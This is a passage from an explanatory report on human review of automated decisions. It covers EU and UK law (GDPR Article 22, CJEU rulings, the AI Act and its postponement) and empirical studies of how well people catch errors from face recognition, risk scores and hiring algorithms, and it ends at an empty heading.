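European data protection law has long set a lower threshold, which is whether a person took part in the decision at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. In the contract and consent cases, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for the police.

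An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" by adding an official to the process and claiming that the decision was no longer automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the weights secret. It argued that its business customers made the decisions.

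The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic of the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it lacked the information.

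The ruling gives actual practice more weight than the official division of labour. It sets no numerical threshold for how strong the reliance has to be, so later courts will have to settle that case by case. Polish counsellors who left more than 99% of profiles unchanged seem to be in a similar position to the bank. The Polish government could have argued that the process was not solely automated because counsellors chose most of the inputs. It would have had more trouble defending its safeguards, because the law that introduced profiling gave job seekers no right to human intervention or to challenge the result.

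No court had to decide this. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled on the more formal ground that parliament should have specified in a statute what data the tool used, rather than leaving that to the government. AlgorithmWatch reports that the government then legislated to abolish profiling by December 2019.

### What a review has to consist of

The EU court described a proper review in more detail in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case that a Belgian human rights group brought over airline passenger data. Under the EU's 2016 passenger name record directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with preset criteria, such as travel patterns that officials associate with trafficking. The directive requires staff to review every match individually by non-automated means, and forbids authorities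 from relying on automated processing alone for decisions that seriously affect someone.

The Court upheld the directive but read it strictly. Member states must give staff clear and precise rules for reviewing matches, so that reviews are uniform and do not discriminate. Reviewers need objective criteria for judging whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The unit must document its reviews so that others can check whether they were lawful. Where the automated result and the human review conflict, authorities must, where appropriate, prefer the human review. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention, partly because it might be impossible to explain why such a system had flagged a passenger.

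These requirements combine elements of both philosophical tests. Guidance and documentation improve a reviewer's epistemic access, while fixed criteria make it possible to trace a match to the people who chose them. The judgment also reports that in 2018 and 2019, individual review showed the automated matches were wrong for at least five out of six people identified. Reviewers in these units therefore reject many outputs, in sharp contrast to Poland. Their task is easier in one respect, because an identity document or a second database can often show that a match is false, whereas a Polish counsellor had no similar way to prove that someone was more employable than the score suggested. The high rejection rate also reflects how poor the matches were.

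The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that have applied since February 2026. These treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can specify by regulation which cases qualify. A parallel rule applies to the police.

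Under the same Act, solely automated decisions are now generally lawful if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tight restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. An organisation can no longer avoid these duties by appointing a nominal reviewer. But it can often go ahead without a meaningful reviewer if it admits that it has none, so for many decisions people must now ask for human involvement afterwards.

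### Oversight and stopping under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the design of a system as well as individual decisions. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for many uses in policing, border control, employment and public benefits, listed in Annex III. The Act's "provider" is usually the supplier, and its "deployer" is the body that uses the system. A public body that builds its own system can be both.

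Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, a reviewer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
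- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

Sterz and colleagues match most of this list to their own conditions. The override and the stop function provide causal power, and the requirements on understanding provide epistemic access. They point out that the list leaves out understanding of a system's inputs. This omission would have mattered in Poland, because much of the distortion arose when counsellors recorded people's circumstances as fixed answers.

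The Polish score might have fallen outside the AI Act altogether. The Act's introductory recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, and a sum of points chosen by civil servants seems to fit that description. But Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of any kind, so a simple formula can fall outside the AI Act and still need a human safeguard.

The stop function must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". For a factory robot, this usually means standing still. The meaning is less obvious for software that ranks benefit claims, because claims keep arriving after the software stops. If the office has no other way to process them, people go unpaid, so a stop that protects them from a bad score harms them in another way. Article 14 gives the reviewer a technical way to interrupt the system but does not provide the staff needed to take over its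 work.

Article 14 adds a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deploying body may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The recitals allow one of them to be the system's operator and suggest that automatic logging of the two checks could be enough. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Public bodies are most likely to use such systems in those fields, so the exception could cover much of what the rule was written for. It also matters that the checks are separate. Sterz and colleagues describe how seeing a system's output first can steer a person's judgment, and seeing a colleague's approval may influence the second checker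 in the same way.

Article 26 requires the deploying body to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The body must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and, where it controls the input data, make sure that the data suit the purpose. If it has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend the system. By this standard, the Polish offices would have had the authority but not the support, because each counsellor had to see so many people.

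The stop function in Article 14 lets a reviewer interrupt the system, but no provision specifies when to use it. Article 26 sets out when the organisation deploying the system must suspend its use, whether or not the reviewer has noticed a problem. The weakness of this duty is that the organisation judges for itself whether there is enough reason for concern.

Other provisions allow or require outsiders to stop a system. Police who use facial recognition to search recorded footage for a suspect generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. Suppliers must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules. National market surveillance authorities can order that a system be corrected, withdrawn or recalled if it presents a risk. Under the GDPR, data protection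 authorities can temporarily or permanently ban the processing of personal data, whether or not the software counts as AI.

### What applies now and what the EU postponed

Many of these duties do not yet bind anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the AI Act because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the amendment delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 14 and 26. For the systems in Annex III, these sections were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

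| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices; staff AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Most rules on penalties and governance | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement powers of market surveillance authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The delay affects organisations that use these systems as well as suppliers. National Law Review lists law enforcement, employment and credit assessment among the postponed uses. The authorities received their enforcement powers on schedule, but according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they can start using them in practice only once member states have set the authorities up. Until December 2027, a European welfare office that uses a high-risk system has no duty under Article 26 to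 appoint competent reviewers or to suspend the system, although the GDPR still applies to the office in full.

Some prohibitions that depend on human involvement are in force. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may use AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use such software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Law enforcement may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. Police need prior authorisation for each use. In an emergency they can start without it, but must request it within 24 hours and stop immediately if the authority refuses. They may never make a decision with adverse legal consequences for someone based on the match alone.

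The 2026 amendment also weakened the general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now have to take measures to support its development. The stricter requirement for trained reviewers of high-risk systems remains in Article 26 but does not apply yet.

### Can a law require good judgement?

A sceptic could object that, even with all these provisions, a legislature can require a supplier to build an override button and an employer to run a training course, but cannot make a tired or indifferent official think carefully about the person behind the file. Sterz and colleagues concede much of this. They find that the AI Act has little direct equivalent to fitting intentions, since the law regulates conduct and largely ignores motives. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work could encourage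 good intentions, but accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly.

The Polish evidence supports the objection in part. Counsellors hardly used the override, although it was available and the handbook explained it. But most of the known reasons lay in decisions made by officials rather than in defects of character. Officials had decided on the caseload, the bonuses, the on-screen warning and the rule that only disagreement needed a written reason, and a legislator could have changed any of them. A law could require a short reason for accepting a profile as well as for changing it, so that agreeing with the computer was no longer the easier choice. This rule would need more staff to work. In the understaffed office that processed 60 to 70 people a day, one extra minute per person would have added at least an hour to the staff's combined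 daily work, and rushed officials might paste in the same sentence every time.

Courts have also long dealt with officials' judgement indirectly, by requiring them to give reasons and overturning decisions whose reasons are poor. The passenger-data ruling takes this approach by requiring criteria for reviewers and records of their reviews. Job seekers in Poland had neither a record they could read nor an appeal, so they had no way to get a counsellor's poor judgement corrected.

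The objection is most persuasive against laws that treat the reviewer as the main safeguard. If good judgement cannot be guaranteed, a government that justifies a risky system by pointing to its reviewer is relying on judgement it has not shown to be good. For this reason, the scholar Ben Green has argued that agencies should have to provide evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch once a system is in use.

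## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Suppose police use live facial recognition to scan 100,000 people on a busy street, ten of whom are on the wanted list. The system detects 90% of wanted people and raises a false alert for 0.1% of everyone else. Officers then get about nine true alerts and 100 false ones, so only about 8% of the alerts are right. False alerts outnumber true ones because almost everyone scanned is not wanted, so even a small error rate produces many false alerts.

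A reviewer who rejects 80% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the true ones would leave about 8.6 true alerts and 20 false ones, raising the share of correct alerts to 30%. This would prevent 80 wrongful stops and lose very few suspects. But officers who act on every approved alert would still stop more than two innocent people for each wanted one. The reviewer also cannot find the tenth wanted person, whose face never triggered an alert.

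In terms of odds, review multiplies the chance that an alert is right by a fixed factor:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of true alerts kept / share of false alerts kept)

If a reviewer approves 95% of the 9 true alerts and 20% of the 100 false ones, the odds that an approved alert is right are 9/100 × 0.95/0.20, or about 0.43, which is a probability of 30%. The reviewer would have to reject more than 91% of the false alerts before most approved alerts were right. Police could achieve about as much with a stricter software setting. If it cut the false-alert rate to 0.01% and still detected nine of the ten wanted people, 47% of alerts would be right before anyone reviewed them.

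### When an override helps

The reviewer in this example works on alerts that are mostly wrong, so rejecting one is usually correct. Many prediction systems are right most of the time, which makes overriding them riskier. If a system gives only yes-or-no outputs, overriding a wrong output makes it right and overriding a right output makes it wrong. Let p be the share of outputs that are right, w the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and r the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. The share of correct decisions after review is:

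p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

This is higher than p only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, so that (1 − p)w is greater than pr. Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

w / r > p / (1 − p)

For a system that is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 9. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if the reviewer overrides wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate of right ones. Suppose the system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who overrides half of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones corrects 50 decisions and spoils 45, so accuracy rises to 90.5%. If the reviewer instead overrides 10% of the right outputs, that spoils 90 decisions and accuracy falls to 86%.

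| Share of outputs that are right | How many times as often the reviewer must override wrong outputs as right ones |
|---|---|
| 8% (the street alerts) | 0.09 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

The staff who check airline passenger data in the EU rank near the top of this table because the great majority of the automated matches they reviewed were wrong. Even rejecting matches at random would have increased the share of correct decisions, though it would have let some genuine suspects through.

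That example shows a weakness in the rule, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. If correcting a wrong output prevents three times as much harm as spoiling a right one causes, the required ratio for the 90% system falls from nine to three. The rule also doesn't fit a tool with three categories, like Durham's HART, because an officer who rejected a "high" rating could still choose wrongly between "moderate" and "low".

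### Comparing faces

Experiments are needed to measure how often real reviewers catch errors. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested how well untrained people reject false matches from four commercial face recognition algorithms. These algorithms score how similar two photographs are and report a match if the score is above a threshold. The researchers ran almost nine million comparisons on high-quality, passport-style photographs of 2,087 people and looked for high scores between photographs of different people.

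The researchers sorted these pairs by security setting. The loosest setting covered thresholds at which the software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. The middle setting ran from there to one in 100,000, and the strictest from there to one in a million. For each algorithm and setting, the researchers took the three pairs of strangers with the highest scores, with one substitution to avoid showing the same person twice. They asked 801 volunteers to judge twelve pairs each, all from one algorithm. Nine pairs showed strangers and three showed the same person. Volunteers answered on a seven-point scale from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

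| Security setting | False matches rejected | False matches wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 91.5% | 8.5% |
| Middle | about 90% | about 10% |
| Strictest | 79% | 21% |

Reviewers caught most of the errors at every setting, but they missed more than twice as many at the strictest setting as at the loosest. The paper's discussion describes detection as falling by more than half, which does not match these results. Reviewers were worse at recognising genuine matches, accepting only 67% of them.

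A reviewer could reject many false matches simply by answering "different" most of the time. To separate skill from this habit, Edakoth and colleagues used a standard measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of genuine matches accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, and a d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart. d′ was 1.81 at the loosest setting, 1.70 at the middle one and 1.24 at the strictest, so reviewers found the two kinds harder to tell apart at the strictest setting.

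Stricter settings leave errors that are harder for people to catch. A low threshold lets through pairs of strangers who look only somewhat alike, and most people notice the differences. Raising the threshold removes those pairs and leaves only strangers whom the software scores as extremely similar, and people often find them similar too.

However, a police force should not loosen its match threshold to make the reviewers' work easier. With a stricter threshold, reviewers may accept a larger share of the false matches, but far fewer people suffer from a mistake. In a million comparisons between strangers, a threshold with an error rate of one in 1,000 produces about 1,000 false matches. If reviewers accept 8.5% of them, about 85 get through. A threshold with an error rate of one in 100,000 produces about ten false matches, and if reviewers accept 21% of them, about two get through.

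The choice of software also affects how often reviewers catch errors. All four algorithms were similarly accurate, but at the strictest setting reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of them and about 29% from another. Buyers who compare only the algorithms' own error rates would miss this difference.

The street example looks less favourable with these reviewers, who would keep six of the nine true alerts and between 9 and 21 of the 100 false ones. Between 22% and 41% of the approved alerts would then be right, and officers would miss three wanted people whom the software had found. These reviewers would introduce more errors than they corrected if more than about three-quarters of the matches were genuine, as at an airport gate where most travellers carry their own passports. The test may have made them too suspicious, since three-quarters of the pairs showed two different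 people.

The volunteers did not see the algorithm's result, so the study measured how well they could compare faces without pressure to agree with a machine. Working reviewers usually know that the software has found a match, and Edakoth and colleagues warn that knowing this could make them less likely to spot false matches. The volunteers also had good photographs and no time limit.

### Poor images and police work

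Police often start with a blurred image from a surveillance camera. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, asked 100 people to compare clear police photographs with versions at lower resolution. With ten pixels between the pupils, participants were right 50.7% of the time, about the same as guessing, but their average confidence was 77%. At five pixels, their accuracy fell to 35.9%, while their confidence was still 70.7%. Participants had little idea how badly they were doing, and a reviewer who doesn't feel unsure may not ask for better evidence.

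Training may not solve this problem. Merino and colleagues describe an experiment by Norell and others in which forensic experts correctly judged 94% to 99% of image pairs when image quality was best, but only 45% to 54% when it was worst.

The first known wrongful arrest after a face recognition search was that of a man named Williams, in Detroit in 2020. Police had a low-resolution security camera still of a shoplifter. Two algorithms compared it with about 49 million photographs, and each returned 243 candidates. An expired driving licence photograph of Williams was ninth on one list. His current licence photograph was in the database but on neither list. An analyst at the Michigan State Police noted that the image was poor, but found several features that seemed to match and chose Williams as the investigative lead. In a database that large, some strangers will look very similar to almost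 anyone, so the analyst faced the kind of comparison that Edakoth's volunteers found hardest.

In London, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed officers reviewing live facial recognition alerts during six of the Metropolitan Police's trials, and published their findings in 2019. Officers judged 26 of 42 alerts credible enough to act on, and managed to stop 22 people. Even after this review, 14 of the 22 were not the person on the list.

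Live facial recognition has improved greatly since then. For the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces, or about one in 300,000. At that rate, the street example would produce no false alerts on most days. These figures measure the software's errors, but not how well officers would recognise a rare false alert after a long run of correct ones.

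### Call workers and faulty risk scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study how experienced staff respond to wrong scores in real cases. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a prediction system has shown them a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that a child will be taken into care or that someone will make another report. If the score for being taken into care is 18 or more, the system labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

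For more than a year, a fault gave the software wrong values for some of its inputs, often zeros where there should have been a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers investigated 66% of all calls the system labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. They therefore rejected wrong labels more often than right ones, even though rejecting a label took extra effort.

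Call workers did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. A social worker then visited each investigated family and decided whether to offer services. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. The call workers had apparently noticed signs of danger that the faulty score did not reflect.

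Staff investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool's introduction, but the share investigated among calls with the highest corrected risk rose from 58% to 71%. Workers generally used the score and departed from it more often when it was wrong, which is close to what the tool's designers would want.

The success was only partial. Workers still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled calls, and they showed no clear tendency to discount exaggerated scores below the highest range. The study also defines an error as a difference from the recalculated score, which is only a forecast, so a worker who agreed with the corrected score was not necessarily right about the child. The later decisions to offer services give some independent support, but only for families the county investigated.

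### Measuring automation bias

Automation bias is hard to measure because people can agree with a machine without being influenced by it. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, illustrates this. Judges there decide whether an arrested person must deposit money (cash bail) or can go home on a signed promise to return to court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and criminal history, helps produce a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw it.

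Judges' decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw it and 69.9% of the time when they did not. Seeing it therefore increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The 75.5% figure alone is weak evidence of automation bias, because most of that agreement would have occurred anyway. The EDPS's description of HART as a classic case of automation bias is also doubtful, because Durham's officers disagreed with it so often.

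Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know that the machine is wrong. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. This is a clear example of reviewers missing a machine's errors, because the radiologists had the evidence they needed to catch them.

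People can also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice takes less of the blame if the person commits another crime. Even a judge who has thought carefully about the case may have this reason to agree with the algorithm, so better training would not remove the effect.

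### Advice that discriminates

Reviewers can also reject many of the machine's recommendations and still fail to stop discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each acted as an employer or a lender, chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, and earned a few euros depending on how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task.

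About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest received advice from a "fair" AI that used neither characteristic. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow either AI. Even when an AI rated one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The authors attribute this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice, rather than to automation bias.

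The advice still affected the results. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI's advice had only a weak influence on each decision, but the effect added up because the bias ran in the same direction across thousands of choices. Bias against applicants of one nationality persisted even with the fair AI, partly because participants preferred people from their own country.

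In the experiment, people who were explicitly warned about discrimination were still no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI than the fair one. This is a problem for the AI Act's requirement on awareness of automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier examine in detail in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

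### Judges who override risk scores

A judge's mistakes are harder to count than a call worker's. If a judge detains someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime or missed a court date if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes exist only for the people judges released.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used their random assignment to get around part of this problem. On average, the cases with recommendations and those without had the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a promise. If judges released fewer of these people on a promise in one group, they must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more of them in that group. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups' errors without knowing the total number in either.

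In interim results from 1,891 cases, showing judges the recommendation did not significantly change how often they were wrong. When they saw it, they released people on a promise against its advice in 17.1% of cases and imposed cash bail against its advice in 7.4%. Automatically following the recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail and, for missed court dates and violent crime, more errors overall, so the judges' overrides were useful as a group.

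Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges would not look careless merely for releasing more people. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

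By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Their discretion increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. But the other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, which means the score was missing some useful information about defendants.

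The better and worse judges overrode the score about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about a violent crime by someone else on release. The court records and the survey are only suggestive evidence of why the judges differed, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) notes that the study covered only 62 judges.

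Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of research on judges and risk scores finds that these tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and does not find that judges rely on them too much. A study they discuss, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that the influence of a sentencing tool in Virginia declined over time. Judges there departed from its advice more leniently for some defendants, depending on age, marital status and employment, but gave Black defendants longer sentences. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and covers only a few tools.

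An override can also produce a better outcome without a better forecast. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied parole officers who could change the supervision level an algorithm recommended. When officers chose stricter supervision, reoffending fell. Closer supervision may deter anyone from crime or help them keep to their conditions, so the fall does not by itself prove that the officers had identified the most dangerous people.

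### Why the studies disagree

Research outside courts and police stations has produced similar contradictions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 studies of people working with AI on data. Even when the software played the same role, offering one suggestion for an expert to accept or reject, some studies found automation bias and others found little or none. Ziadeh and Knoche blame vague task descriptions, artificial settings and too little testing with the people who would use the systems.

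Access to other information probably explains much of the difference. Allegheny's call workers could hear what the caller said and look up the family's records, so they could see a past case that the faulty software had counted as zero. The best bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, professionals saw only the characteristics that the generic AI used. They could object to the weight it gave to gender, but had no separate evidence that it was wrong about a particular applicant.

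The type of task also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most evidence of automation bias comes from tasks where a person could in principle establish the right answer, such as diagnosing an illness or finding a fault in a cockpit. Distrust of algorithms appears more often in forecasts of human behaviour, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong. This fits the contrast between the radiologists, who accepted wrong suggestions, and the judges, who often ignored the score. Results from medicine therefore do not transfer easily to welfare offices and courts.

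Training helps if it teaches people to judge the evidence for themselves. Allegheny's workers had screened calls for years without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who join after such a tool arrives will learn to judge calls without it. Length of service alone is a poor guide to skill, since the better and worse bail judges had similar experience. Feedback may matter more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that lay people predicted reoffending fairly well when researchers immediately told them whether they were right, and considerably worse in studies without this feedback. Judges and caseworkers rarely get feedback this quickly, and they may get none about people they detain or refuse.

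Explanations from the software have had mixed results. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, cite an experiment in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice but no more accurate. In their own experiment, 48 people without legal training made parole decisions. Their decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity when the AI's advice came with a chart of its supposed ethnic bias than when they decided alone. However, the researchers generated the bias figures randomly and balanced the advice across groups. The charts may have reminded participants to be fair, but the experiment could not test whether people would use accurate charts to catch a biased system.

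Time pressure and complex tasks tend to make people rely more on automation. Ziadeh and Knoche add that overloaded users sometimes stop using the system instead, and that researchers do not know why users react differently. Laboratory results may therefore overestimate how well reviewers catch errors on the job. The face-matching volunteers could take as long as they liked over twelve pairs, while a border guard has only seconds for each traveller.

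High stakes can make reviewers more careful or more willing to defer to the machine. Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found less automation bias among people who were socially accountable for their decisions. A call worker who ignores a child in danger has far more to worry about than a volunteer in an online experiment. But Albright's bail judges had a reason to follow lenient advice, because doing so reduced their liability. Accountability makes people more careful only if they must also answer for mistakes they make by agreeing with the machine.

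Studies also count different things as errors, which partly explains why the two bail studies conflict. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as the court used it, including its strict threshold for cash bail, and counted every unnecessary cash deposit against it. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness and tested only how well judges and the algorithm ranked people by risk. An algorithm can rank defendants better than most judges and still lead to worse decisions if officials set its threshold too low.

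The same problem affects the hiring and lending experiment. Gaudeul and colleagues' generic AI predicted applicants' performance more accurately than their fair AI (about 91% against 85%), though they had no separate data to test either on. An employer who cared only about performance would therefore think it a mistake to override the generic AI, even when doing so prevented a woman from losing a job because of her sex.

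## Checking whether the human review itself works

Studies of bail judges, call workers and recruiters measure how particular groups of reviewers performed. They cannot tell a welfare office how well its own staff handle its own software under its own caseload. To find out, the office has to examine the human part of the system as well as the software. This examination is called reflexive review, and it covers three questions:

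- Effect: do reviewers change outcomes, and are the changed outcomes better?
- Pressure: do the organisation's aims and targets distort what reviewers do?
- Legitimacy: does the reviewers' presence make a system look acceptable when it is not justified?

Whether human review works is a separate question from whether the system should have been introduced. A system can be unjustified even if skilled reviewers catch nearly every error, and review can fail in a justified system if reviewers have no time to read the files. Reviewers may also be badly placed to raise these questions. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) warns of "induced irreflexivity", in which automated systems press people to decide without asking who is really making the decision or what will follow from it.

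### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the most detailed argument about legitimacy. Green collected 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement about a particular output, which excludes audits of the whole system and city council votes.

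The argument has four steps:

1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms because they expect a person to correct errors and bias and to take individual circumstances into account.
2. People cannot do this reliably. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and give more weight to whatever the software highlights. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.
3. The requirement therefore gives false assurance. It calms public concern and leaves the harms in place, so agencies adopt tools they should have improved or abandoned.
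4. It also shifts blame from the leaders and suppliers who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

Green illustrates the third step with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings to accompany the score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. If it may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it. Green's objection applies even if the score is only one factor among many, because a single factor can decide the sentence in a close case.

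Agencies can also promote an algorithm's strengths, then point to the human reviewer to play down its influence when people object. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When the public raised concerns, the service described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

One of Green's points applies even when reviewers do their job well. If police used face recognition to identify everyone at a lawful protest, and reviewers corrected every mismatch, the police would have an accurate list of protesters. Better review would not address the objection to making such a list, and could make the system harder to oppose.

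### The appeal of a human in the loop

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) name the practice after "greenwashing". They object to the phrase "human in the loop", which they trace to remotely controlled machines, where sensors send readings to an operator whose instructions go back to the same machine. A decision on a benefit claim goes out to a household instead, so the phrase does not describe what the official can see or change. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask what effect the person is supposed to have and whether there is evidence of it. Without such evidence, they consider humanwashing likely. This may be too quick, because an effect that nobody has measured can still exist, but an agency that advertises its reviewers is well placed to measure their effect.

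Agencies benefit from mentioning a reviewer even if the reviewer achieves nothing. Johann Laux, who leads the Oxford Internet Institute's project on the law of human oversight, explains in an institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. If that human is ineffective, their trust is misplaced. The AI Act also aims to build trust, and according to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, its requirement for effective oversight should help do this and so encourage people and organisations to adopt AI.

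### Replies to Green

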